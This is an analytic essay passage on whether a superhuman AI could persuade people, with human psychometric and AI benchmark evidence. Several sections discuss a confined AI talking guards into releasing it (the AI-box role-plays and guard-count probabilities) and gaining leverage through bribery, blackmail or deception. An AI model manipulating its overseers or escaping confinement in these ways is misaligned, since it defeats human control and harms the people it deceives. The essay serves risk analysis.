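There is even an argument that a speaker could control a listener completely. If a body can perform an action, some state of the brain produces that action, and the right words or sounds might bring about that state. Researchers can do something similar to artificial neural networks by changing an image in ways that a person would barely notice but that cause the network to misidentify it. The method works best when they know the network's weights, and a speaker has no comparable knowledge of a listener's brain. What a person says is a poor guide to the details of how their brain works. Similarly,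 two computers can show the same picture while one runs Windows and the other Linux, and an attack written for one will usually fail on the other. More intelligence would help a system use the clues it had, but it couldn't supply missing measurements. Even with those measurements, the brain might be too chaotic to control.

Even if complete control is impossible, that doesn't rule out the middle levels. A confined system might not need more than those, because a person can be persuaded to plug in a network cable without being completely controlled.

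Yudkowsky tried to show that an AI could escape confinement through conversation alone. In a handful of role-plays, he played a confined AI and typed messages to a person who played its guard. Some of the guards agreed to let it out. The players did not publish the transcripts, so outsiders can't tell what persuaded the guards. The guards also knew that they were writing to a human and that no dangerous machine would go free. The role-plays show that some people will give in under those conditions, but they don't show how much more a superintelligence could achieve, because none took part. Real prisoners have much stronger reasons to talk their way past their guards, and they seldom succeed.

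### Is there room above the best human persuaders?

Charismatic leaders may be weaker evidence than they seem that exceptional social skill has exceptional effects. Most famous politicians rose to power once, in one country, and it is hard to think of any who did it again in a very different political setting. Barak and Edelman make a similar point about business, where Steve Jobs did far better at Apple than at NeXT. If political talent worked like chess talent, which lets a champion beat almost anyone in any city, the same politicians should succeed wherever they went. Perhaps they were the right people at the right moment, and others would otherwise have filled their roles.

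Repeated political success would be rare even if skill mattered a great deal, because a political career takes decades and few countries would elect a foreigner. Lenin failed for years before war created an opening for him, which suggests that circumstances matter enormously, but also that someone who is prepared can wait for the right ones. An AI system could wait too, or it could support many candidates in many places and abandon the ones who failed. Doing so would depend on patience, money and contacts at least as much as on eloquence.

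In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom". Some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, have none. Others have little because people already get most of the value. Grace suggests, for example, that existing forks are already 95% as good as forks can be. In other tasks, such as weather forecasting, further improvement quickly becomes too hard for anyone. She expects more headroom where speed matters, where human methods are clumsy, or where success means beating an opponent.

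Persuasion has features from both lists. People are unpredictable, and a listener who already agrees can't be won over again. But human persuaders are clumsy in some ways. A canvasser, for example, forgets most of what each voter said and can talk to only one household at a time. A slightly better speaker may win every debate, but neither side gains if the other improves too. Grace describes a possible future in which much better advertisements soon meet much better resistance, and brilliant AI prosecutors face equally brilliant AI defence lawyers. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the domains that matter, but considers the question open.

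Evolution gives some reason to think that people are closer to the limit of skill in persuasion than in mathematics, because natural selection acted directly on social skill. But selection also favoured listeners who were hard to fool, and matching other humans falls far short of being as persuasive as possible.

### A prediction about acting against one's own interest

In Knight Columbia's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the argument testable by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argued that both tasks have a high "irreducible error", error that comes from randomness in the events themselves, and that people are already close to that limit.

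Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers only persuading people to act against their own self-interest, which excludes a lot. They criticise earlier tests in which the listener had nothing to lose by agreeing, or at most gave up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any persuasion. They think such tests are poor evidence that an AI system could talk someone into doing something dangerous. The criticism is fair, but a person can do great harm without acting against their own interest, or without realising that they are. An engineer who believes a system is safe, and connects it to the internet to finish a project early, may think that everyone will benefit. The prediction could be correct even if AI systems were very good at this kind of persuasion. It would also be hard to test, because people disagree about what someone's interests are, and a good persuader may change what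 the listener takes them to be.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid progress in AI, accepts in its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that some error is irreducible, but asks why the limit should happen to lie at the human level. The group argues that the best persuader in a village of a hundred people would seem remarkable only until you met the best in a city of a million. People who had seen only their own village might not have predicted anyone as charismatic as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. The group compares assuming that the limit is at the human level to learning that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must also be the speed of light.

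This is a good reason not to treat the best human as the limit, but we can't infer from it how far above the best human the limit is. If talent follows a bell curve, the best of a hundred people will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of eight billion about 6.4, so each large increase in population raises the top level of talent by less. The group thinks talent has a longer tail than a bell curve, which would put the best people further above average. Either way, a speaker with much more talent could still change only slightly more minds.

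Forecasting, the other half of the prediction, shows how both sides could be partly right. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander believes developers who say their systems have beaten prediction markets by wide margins. He then asked in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) how much better the best possible forecaster could be. On his scale, professional human forecasters score about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and perfect foresight 100. He estimated the best possible AI's score at 56, 65 or 85 from three comparisons with earlier advances, the last of which was the rise of chess programs past human champions.

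Alexander illustrates those scores with an imagined prediction market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen. The best possible AI would on average put the chance at 54%, 56% or 62%, which would make it clearly superhuman but still uncertain. His estimates are rough, and forecasting differs from persuasion, but a system could similarly be more persuasive than any human and still fail to persuade most of its listeners.

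### When a small advantage is enough

A small advantage can still decide a contest. Suppose two campaigns compete for 10,001 undecided voters, and one has a 51% chance of winning each voter. If the voters decide independently, that campaign wins the majority about 98% of the time. With only 101 voters, it would win about 58% of the time. A slight edge with each person can therefore be enough for the system to win, if it can use that edge on many people.

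Real voters don't decide independently. A scandal or a recession can move all of them in the same direction, and a one-point advantage then makes little difference unless the race is close. The advantage could also vanish if the other campaign has a similar system, although the contest would still be different from before because voters would be hearing from two very good persuaders.

Repetition helps in a different way when a system needs only one person to agree. Suppose each guard has a 1% chance of letting a confined system out. If the system can approach 300 guards who don't talk to each other, it has about a 95% chance of finding one who will. If it were twice as persuasive, so that each guard had a 2% chance of agreeing, it would need about 150 guards for the same result. Doubling its skill therefore has almost the same effect as doubling the number of guards it can reach. Limiting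 the system to three guards cuts its chance of getting out to about 3% at the lower level of skill and 6% at the higher one. If the guards warn each other, later attempts are much less likely to work than the first.

The claim that slight superiority is enough therefore seems right for some goals and wrong for others. It is most plausible for a system that already has many listeners, can try repeatedly without anyone noticing, and has no equally capable opponent. Greater intelligence might help a system obtain these conditions, but they are separate from intelligence. A small advantage adds little influence when the system gets only one conversation with one careful person.

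### Influence that does not depend on eloquence

People often get others to do things without changing their minds, by paying, threatening or deceiving them. A reader of *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded that bribery and blackmail work better than convincing someone that a request is good. The reader inferred that AI would eventually become vastly superhuman at persuasion, since it could find out each person's secrets, fears and desires.

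Bribery and blackmail both require more than intelligence. A bribe requires money, and the person taking it has to believe that the money will arrive. Blackmail requires a damaging secret and some way to reveal it. Intelligence can help a system earn money or discover secrets over time, but a very intelligent system that has no money on the day it needs the guard's help can't outbid a less intelligent rival who does. Deception depends more directly on ability, because a convincing lie has to fit what the listener already knows. Even so, a listener may expose an excellent forged message by telephoning its supposed sender.

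Trust and authority can matter more than any of these. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) says that power comes largely from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. He thinks that defining intelligence as achieving one's goals across many domains confuses it with power, since by that definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Donald Trump can command a government because hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate. Having many inventors like Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, helped Britain build an empire, but Trevithick's inventions gave him little control over anyone, and he died in poverty.

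Grace also argues that individuals gain power through more than intelligence. Money, allies, social standing and evident trustworthiness all help, and AI systems may have little of any of them. She says people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a useful advantage but hardly enough to give them power over everyone else. However, these comparisons are between humans, whose abilities cover a narrow range compared with what a superintelligence might have. A reader of Patel's essay added that no human combines a great physicist's understanding, a successful politician's feel for people and the ability to work as thousands of cooperating copies.

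The limits that Patel and Grace describe come mostly from what people allow a system to do, and people can change their minds about that, for example because the system gives good advice. An adviser whose recommendations keep working gains influence without being charming or even especially articulate. If a system ran a company much better than any human could, employees and investors would soon follow its suggestions. In such cases, skill at physical goals leads to influence over people, even if it never carries over to persuasion.

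This is already happening on a small scale. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions. They used it because they found it helpful, not because it had persuaded them to.

Barak and Edelman's distinction between two kinds of work is more useful here than it was for persuasion. When an AI adviser recommends selling a product at a loss to gain market share, the managers can check whether market share rises. When an AI chief executive recommends a ten-year strategy that nobody else can follow, the board has to trust it blindly, and Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would. But a good record on decisions the board can check might persuade it to risk the strategy. A customer whose AI-designed turbines have run well for ten years has good reason to trust the AI's next turbine design and much less reason to trust its opinion about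 who should run the company, but customers don't always make that distinction.

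## Studies of people and apes: do technical and social skill go together?

People who do well at one kind of mental work tend to do well at others, so there is some reason to trust a good human engineer's judgement of people. Psychologists have measured this tendency for more than a century. Its strength varies a lot for selling, bargaining and leading, and it doesn't establish how practising only technical work affects social skill.

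### The general factor

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, tested 24 children at a village school on how small a difference they could notice between two sounds, two lights or two weights. Three people separately graded the children's intelligence, in class or outside it. Comparing each sense with each grader gave nine correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that scores on one measure don't tend to rise or fall with scores on the other. If sharp senses were unrelated to intelligence, about half of the nine should have been negative. All nine were positive, with an average of 0.38.

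At a second school, children who did well in classics also tended to do well in French, English and mathematics, and to be better at telling two notes apart. Musical talent correlated more strongly with mathematics (0.51) than with telling notes apart (0.40).

Inaccurate tests make correlations look smaller than they are, so Spearman corrected for the error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(agreement among the first set of measures × agreement among the second set)

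In the village school, the gradings of intelligence correlated 0.55 with each other, and the three senses correlated 0.25 with each other. Dividing 0.38, the correlation between the gradings and the senses, by √(0.55 × 0.25) gives about 1. Spearman checked the method on a target with numbered bands. A man and a woman each fired at the same series of bands, and their hits correlated 0.52. The formula raised this to 1, the correct value because they had aimed at the same bands.

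Spearman concluded that all intellectual work draws on one common function. The correction had nearly tripled a correlation measured in 24 children, so the exact value of 1 deserves little weight. But later researchers found the same pattern of positive correlations in far larger samples. They summarise it with a single statistical dimension called the general factor, or g. It typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on any one test. The rest comes from more specific skills and from chance.

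Many of the correlations between ability and social success are 0.3 or lower. At 0.3, one measure accounts for 9 percent (0.3 squared) of the variation in the other. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone above the median on the first has about a 60 percent chance of being above the median on the second, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. If technical and social skill also followed bell curves and correlated at 0.3, an engineer with more technical skill than 999 people in 1,000 would typically be good with people but not exceptional, with more social skill than about 82 in 100.

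A general factor can arise without a single general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests will also correlate if each one draws on many small, independent abilities and the tests share some of them. Suppose a mind has 200 of these abilities and each test uses 60 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will then share about 18 abilities, and the correlation between them will be about 18/60, or 0.3. Thomson's explanation is close to Hanson's view that a capable mind consists of many separate tools.

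The two explanations predict the same human test scores but have different implications for machines. If one central ability produces the correlations, improving that ability in a machine should help with almost everything. If overlapping parts produce them, a machine's skills depend on which parts it has, and engineers could build a system with nearly all the parts needed for turbine design and very few of those needed for conversation.

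### Reading other people's feelings

Spearman did not test whether the children could change anyone's mind. Tests of emotion recognition come a little closer to persuasion, because a speaker needs to notice when a listener is bored or annoyed. The test-taker watches or listens to someone expressing a feeling and picks the feeling from a list. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between emotion recognition ability and intelligence* (2019), which pooled 133 samples, found an average correlation of 0.19 with intelligence. The link was stronger for tests that showed the face, voice and body together than for tests that used still pictures. School achievement, such as SAT scores, had no relation to emotion recognition.

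Emotional intelligence is a broader idea, and researchers use the name for two things. One is an ability, measured by questions with right and wrong answers. The other is a mixture of personality traits, skills and people's opinions of themselves. Joseph and Newman (2015), in *Emotional Intelligence*, conclude that the ability is part of intelligence, like verbal ability and quantitative reasoning. After researchers account for general intelligence and personality, scores for this ability explain only another 0.2 percent of the differences in job performance, or 1.5 percent in jobs that require people to manage the feelings they show, such as flight attendant. In their 2010 meta-analysis, also called *Emotional Intelligence*, Joseph and Newman report that higher scores go with better performance in those jobs and worse performance in jobs where feelings matter little.

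This is weaker evidence for carry-over than it first seems. Understanding feelings appears to be part of general intelligence, but the main test scores each answer by how many people in a reference group chose it, as Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues (2017) explain in *Sense and sensibility*. Someone who read a face better than the majority would lose marks. In the part of the test that uses photographs of faces, the most popular answer to 15 of the 20 questions is that the emotion is "not at all" present. A test like this can identify people who are unusually bad at reading others, but it is poor at identifying people who are unusually good at it, and a persuasive superintelligence would have to be very good.

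### Selling

Sales work offers a more direct measure of persuasion, because a company can count what each person sold. Vinchur (1998), in *A Metaanalytic Review of Predictors of Job-Performance for Salespeople*, reports that general cognitive ability correlated 0.40 with supervisors' ratings of salespeople but only 0.04 with their actual sales. Supervisors also tended to rate older salespeople higher (0.26), although older salespeople sold no more than younger ones (−0.06).

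Luck probably isn't the main reason for the 0.04 correlation between ability and sales. Sales figures do depend partly on luck, such as who gets the rich territory, and this pulls correlations towards zero. But a strong drive to achieve correlated 0.41 with objective sales, and potency, a part of extraversion, correlated 0.26, which would be very unlikely if sales were mostly luck. It's more likely that supervisors reward things that ability does help with, such as knowing the product or speaking well in meetings. Able salespeople may also be good at impressing supervisors, which is a kind of social skill, but they don't seem to have impressed customers as much.

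An average near zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions. In *When Intelligence is (Dys)Functional for Achieving Sales Performance*, Verbeke, Belschak and colleagues (2008) studied two groups of salespeople. One sold advertising space for a single company, and the other sold complex products in several industries. The study examined general ability together with social competence (skill at reading a situation and adjusting to it). Salespeople high in both sold the most. Those with high general ability but low social competence sold the least, even less than those low in both.

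Extra ability seems to have done harm here, which is worse than lacking some of what persuasion needs. Perhaps a clever salesperson who can't tell that the customer has lost interest keeps explaining for longer. Verbeke and colleagues think people learn social competence through training and experience, so on their account a very able system would still have to learn it.

Other research on sales has produced conflicting results. Grobelny (2018), in *Predictive Validity toward Job Performance of General and Specific Mental Abilities*, cites one review that found correlations of 0.31 to 0.34 between mental ability and job performance for clerks and sales staff, but also several studies that found no link for salespeople. Results for other jobs also vary. One review found correlations of 0.33 for engineers and 0.16 for drivers, while other research found correlations as high as 0.71 for laboratory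 specialists and mechanics. A recent estimate for all jobs, based on data from this century, is 0.22. Grobelny's own study of 4,033 Polish job candidates also found that the link depended on occupation, though the candidates reported their own salaries and rated their own success at meeting targets.

The sales evidence therefore somewhat supports the idea that ability helps less with persuasion than with technical work, but the size of the difference depends heavily on whether researchers measure performance by sales or by bosses' ratings.

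### Bargaining

A negotiator can succeed by getting a larger share of what is available or by finding a deal that is worth more to both sides. Researchers have studied the two separately in classroom exercises. In one exercise, 184 pairs of management students bargained over the unit price of an industrial commodity, so each dollar one side gained was a dollar the other lost. The seller was not to accept less than $10, and the buyer was not to pay more than $35. The students' scores on the Graduate Management Admission Test, which measures verbal and mathematical ability, were almost unrelated to how well they did (the correlation was 0.09 for buyers and 0.02 for sellers).

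In a second exercise, 49 pairs negotiated a shop's lease in a new shopping mall and could invent terms that suited both sides. This time a pair's combined test score correlated 0.40 with the total value of the agreement. Unexpectedly, when the student playing the mall's developer had a higher score, the shop got a better deal (a correlation of 0.50), while the developer did slightly worse, if anything (−0.26). With so few pairs, the negative correlation could easily be due to chance.

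Schlegel and colleagues had 130 people negotiate in pairs over an employment contract with eight issues, such as salary and holidays, and paid them according to the points they earned. Neither person could see how many points the other would get for each option. General mental ability had no detectable relation to the outcomes. People who were better at recognising emotions reached agreements with a higher total value, and their partners earned more. The study was too small to detect weak effects reliably.

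These exercises may understate the role of ability. In *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013) pooled the research on negotiation and found that cognitive ability predicted outcomes, contrary to a long-standing view that differences between people hardly matter. The effects were stronger in field data than in the laboratory. But it is easier to see how ability helps in the lease exercise than in the commodity exercise. A capable negotiator notices that one side cares about the opening date and the other about the rent, and proposes a trade. The listener agrees because the offer has improved, much as managers follow an adviser whose advice works. A system could get a lot of agreement this way without being able to talk anyone into a bad deal.

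### Leading

*Intelligence and leadership* (2004) pooled 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. It rose to 0.27 after correcting for leaders' narrower range of ability compared with the whole population. Unlike in sales, the correlation was about as strong for objective measures of leadership as for other people's impressions. But it was stronger when researchers asked how intelligent the leader seemed than when they gave the leader a written test. People may find it easier to follow someone who seems clever, or may assume that a successful leader must be clever.

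The link may also reverse at high levels of ability. Among several hundred middle managers at multinational companies, those with higher IQs were rated as better leaders by their colleagues up to an IQ of about 120, but ratings fell above that. One theory had predicted a peak near that point, because followers have trouble understanding a leader who is much more intelligent than they are. The decline is less certain than the rise because few managers had very high scores. It also depends on how those managers spoke, since a system that understood its listeners well enough could choose simpler words, as many able people do.

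### Swedish mayors, executives and doctors

For decades, Swedish men took cognitive tests when they registered for military service. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues linked the scores to the men's later careers. Barak and Edelman use the results to support their argument about long plans. The average score is about 5, and the standard deviation is 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
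|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 513 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman point out that the executives and politicians generally earn more than the professionals, although their jobs seem to demand less of the ability that the tests measure. This is a fair point about whom society promotes, but it doesn't show how much ability helps a mayor. The averages describe the people who got each job, and each job has its own selection process. Swedish medical schools reject applicants with mediocre grades, but a candidate for mayor doesn't need good grades to be elected. Doctors would therefore score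 higher than mayors even if an extra point of ability helped a mayor far more than it helped a doctor.

Selection can also create a trade-off that doesn't exist in the population. Suppose half of all people are clever, half are charming, and the two traits are unrelated. A political party accepts as candidates everyone who has at least one of these traits and rejects everyone else. All of its charmless candidates are then clever, but only half of its charming ones are. A researcher who studied only the candidates would conclude that charm and cleverness work against each other.

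Comparing chief executives with one another involves fewer differences in the type of work, and it supports the opposite conclusion. Those who ran the largest firms scored almost a point higher than those who ran the smallest. This doesn't prove that ability made them better leaders, because larger firms may prefer graduates of more selective universities. Measuring how much ability helps in politics would require comparing mayors of different ability who ran in similar towns against similar opponents.

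### What practice in one skill does for another

A correlation between technical and social skill doesn't show that practising one improves the other. Similarly, people with long arms tend to have long legs, but exercising the arms does nothing for the legs. When skill does carry over in people, psychologists call it transfer, or far transfer if the two skills have little in common.

Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested for it in 1901, in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions*. They had people practise estimating the areas of small rectangles until they were much better at it, then tested them on larger rectangles and other shapes. Their improvement on these was at most about half as great as on the practised figures. Practice at judging lines of about an inch didn't help with lines of six inches or more. Few people took part,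 but it's striking that much of the improvement didn't carry over between such similar tasks. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice helps with a new task only as far as the two tasks share elements, which again resembles Hanson's picture of separate parts.

More than a century later, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed experiments on chess lessons, music lessons and memory exercises in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017). Children who learned chess improved at mathematics and other school subjects by about a third of a standard deviation on average. But many of the experiments compared them with children who were given no new activity, and any new activity with an enthusiastic teacher can raise scores for a while. When the comparison group also had a new activity, the benefits were close to zero. In 2019 Sala, Gobet and colleagues combined the results of many earlier reviews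 and reached the same conclusion about far transfer.

Schooling is the best counterexample. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled studies with more than 600,000 participants and estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by one to five points. But a year of school gives students many hundreds of hours of practice in reading, arithmetic, memory and reasoning, and IQ tests draw on all of them. School therefore seems more like training on many related tasks at once than like a chess course that improves geometry.

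None of these researchers trained people in engineering and then measured how persuasive they became. But if learning chess doesn't noticeably improve people's mathematics, it would be surprising if learning turbine design made them better at canvassing. The positive correlations could still arise because some people learn most things faster than others, whether through better memory, health or schools. A fast learner who studies both engineering and salesmanship will end up good at both, while one who studies only engineering may remain a poor salesperson. This fits the idea of a shared method much better than the idea of carry-over.

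### Apes and two-year-olds

Comparing apes with young children avoids one problem with these studies, that adult humans have all had years of schooling. Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007). The children could talk but had not yet learned to read or count properly.

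In the physical tests, participants had to track a hidden reward after the experimenter moved it, choose the larger of two amounts, and work out which tool or object would produce a reward. In the social tests, they had to copy a solution someone had demonstrated, find a reward by following a pointing hand or a glance, and work out what another person had been trying to do. This last task tests a simple part of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend.

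On the physical tests, children and chimpanzees both succeeded about 68 percent of the time, and orangutans 59 percent. The chimpanzees were better than the children at using a stick to reach a reward. On the social tests, the children succeeded about 74 percent of the time, but the two ape species succeeded only 33 to 36 percent of the time. The gap was widest for copying a demonstration, which most of the children but very few of the apes could do.

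Herrmann and colleagues proposed that humans have special skills for learning from other people, and that children later use those skills to acquire the physical knowledge that makes adults so much better than apes at engineering. If intelligence were a single quantity, the children should have been ahead of the apes by roughly the same amount on both kinds of test, or level with the apes on both.

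The primatologist Frans de Waal and colleagues objected in 2008 that a human had given the tests to every species. The children were tested by a member of their own species, usually with a parent close by, while the apes had to read the gestures of a different animal. This is a serious problem for the social half of the comparison, because a chimpanzee may well find it harder to follow a human's glance or copy a human's hands than to do the same with another chimpanzee. The apes' good results on the physical tests do show that a human experimenter didn't upset them or make them lose interest.

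How individuals differ within a species is a separate question, closer to Spearman's. *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children and Chimpanzees* (2010), by Herrmann and colleagues, examined which tests the same individuals tended to do well on. Both species had a separate factor for spatial tasks. The chimpanzees had one other factor, which covered physical and social tasks together, while the children had separate physical and social factors. So a chimpanzee that was good at non-spatial physical problems tended to be good at social ones too, whereas in children the two abilities were already partly separate by the age of two and a half.

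In *Chimpanzee Intelligence Is Heritable* (2014), William Hopkins and colleagues gave most of these tests to 99 captive chimpanzees. They found a general factor and attributed about half of the differences in overall scores to genes. When Vanessa Schmitt and colleagues gave the tests to baboons and macaques in 2012, the monkeys did about as well as apes on many tasks, although apes have much larger brains. Either brain size matters less than most people assume or the tests are too crude to show its effect.

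Dogs show the opposite combination, social skill without technical skill. Chimpanzees are far better with tools, but Brian Hare and colleagues reported in *The Domestication of Social Cognition in Dogs* (2002) that dogs were better at finding hidden food by using human signals such as pointing. Puppies with little experience of people could also do this, whereas wolves raised by humans did poorly. Breeding by humans seems to have improved this one social skill without making dogs good with tools. Following a pointing hand is very different from persuading someone, but the result shows that the two kinds of skill can develop separately.

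### Did intelligence evolve for social life?

In *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey offered an older theory of why humans and other primates have such large brains. He observed that apes do well on difficult laboratory problems but seem to need little ingenuity to find food in the wild. He suggested that they need their intelligence mainly for dealing with each other. An ape in a group has to keep track of allies and rivals whose behaviour changes in response to its own, as a chess opponent's does.

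Humphrey thought people also apply this social intelligence to things that aren't social, sometimes with poor results. A gambler who keeps betting on red because it has lost several times acts as though the roulette wheel might give in to persistence. So even if the same intelligence serves both purposes, habits that work on people can fail on objects. A machine could make the reverse mistake by treating an offended customer as a fault to correct.

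In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar reported that, as the theory predicted, primates with a larger neocortex (the outer layer of the brain) relative to the rest of the brain tend to live in larger groups. His finding made the theory popular, but the evidence is less clear now. In *Primate Brain Size Is Predicted by Diet but Not Sociality* (2017), Alex DeCasien and colleagues used data on more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Fruit-eaters tend to have larger brains than leaf-eaters, perhaps because fruit is harder to find or because it supplies more energy for growing a brain.

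If Humphrey is right, social skill came before engineering, so human evolution, like the Moon landing, offers little support for inferring social skill from technical skill. If diet was more important, our ancestors' brains grew partly to solve physical problems, such as remembering where fruit ripens, and social skill may have benefited. That would be a better precedent for an AI system that starts with technical tasks. But the benefit would have come over millions of years, during which natural selection could act on social skill directly.

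### A narrow range and a lifetime of practice

Nearly everyone in these studies has an IQ between 70 and 145, and a correlation that is weak within that range could be strong outside it. Height barely predicts who scores the most among professional basketball players, because they are nearly all tall, but a team of eight-year-olds would lose to any professional team. A superintelligence might differ from the best salesperson by more than the salesperson differs from a child.

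The correlation could also be weaker at higher levels of ability. Spearman noticed in the 1920s that test scores correlate less strongly among very able people than among less able ones, and later studies have mostly found the same pattern. So an average engineer and a very talented one may differ less in social skill than the correlation for the whole population suggests. Human data can't settle whether anything similar happens in machines.

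The second limit is that everyone in these studies has already had years of practice with people. A twenty-year-old has been awake for more than 100,000 hours and has spent many of them talking to others, watching them, or trying to get something from them. The engineers have all asked for a pay rise, comforted a friend or argued with a parent. So when engineers are reasonably good with people, we can't tell how much of that comes from general ability and how much from twenty years of practice, which would have helped them even if they had never learned engineering.

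It would be informative to study a person with great technical skill and no social experience, but no such person exists. Children in badly understaffed orphanages come closest to having no social contact, but they have usually also missed out on play, good food and lessons, and many fall behind on intelligence tests. Developers of an AI system, however, can choose what it practises and compare its performance before and after.

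## Correlations among AI test scores

Researchers have given hundreds of language models the same tests, much as psychologists do with people. If the models that are best at technical work also tended to be best at dealing with people, that would be some evidence that the two skills develop together in machines. But most published scores come from technical tests, so the answer depends heavily on a few recent studies of social skill.

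### From a table of scores to one factor

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Researchers put the columns on a common scale by subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. They then find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. If all its weights are positive, a model that is high on it tends to do well on every benchmark, and researchers call the component a general factor. The second component is the weighted sum that accounts for as much as possible of the remaining differences.

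The first component's share of the variance (the total variation in the table) depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If every pair among K benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, then

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

If four benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.9, the first principal component accounts for about 92 percent of the variance in their standardized scores, compared with 25 percent if they are uncorrelated. A large share therefore mainly means that the scores rise and fall together, and doesn't explain why they do.

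Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

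Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied factor analysis, a closely related method, to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor explained 75 percent of the variance, compared with roughly half in people, and every benchmark had a correlation above 0.76 with that factor.

They also adapted three psychological tests and gave them to ten models. Average scores on these tests correlated 0.86 with the models' general benchmark scores. One test was a picture version of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern. Psychologists treat it as a classic measure of abstract reasoning, but its correlation was only 0.09. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that a new kind of test, such as a social one, may not follow the general factor.

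### What the second component suggests

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after the general factor. In this larger and more varied set of benchmarks, the first component captured about half of the variance. The second was only just distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps on a computer, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named this component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all OpenAI models.

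Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same general factor. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, but customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them.

Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics. Coding and mathematics are both exact subjects in which a program can check the answer. If progress in one brings only limited progress in the other, either is unlikely to bring much skill at persuasion.

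### The rise and fall of the general factor

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) grouped models by release date and analysed each group separately. The analysis used four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding.

| Release dates | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
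| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The models kept improving throughout, but a single factor explained a shrinking share of the differences between them. The best-supported change is the drop from 92 to 77 percent during 2024, measured with a fifth benchmark of very hard science questions included. Krakauer attributes this to specialisation, since some developers were training models to reason at length while others concentrated on code. Easy benchmarks may also have contributed, because once most models score above 90 percent in school arithmetic, a few stray errors can decide their order.

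The last figure, 64 percent, is very weak evidence of a further fall because it comes from only four models. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of the seven models in the previous group, about one shuffle in twenty gave a share of 64 percent or more. With four models, a share that high would occur by chance much more often.

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative. The subtraction produces most of this pattern by itself. When five benchmarks have almost equal weights, the remainders for each model add up to about zero, so a model that is above its expected level on one benchmark has to be below it on others. This alone makes the average correlation about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The negative correlations are therefore weak evidence for his conclusion that, apart from the general factor, skills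 trade off against each other. If they did, a developer might have to sacrifice social skill to get technical skill.

### Why technical scores rise together

Newer language models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate if the models tested span several years. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. One benchmark in Epoch AI's comparison includes models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models released that far apart in the same order.

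Krakauer corrected for this by estimating how fast scores on each benchmark rose over time and comparing each model with the score expected for its release date. On the five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. All the correlations stayed positive and averaged 0.71, so models that scored higher than expected for their release date on one benchmark still tended to do so on the others.

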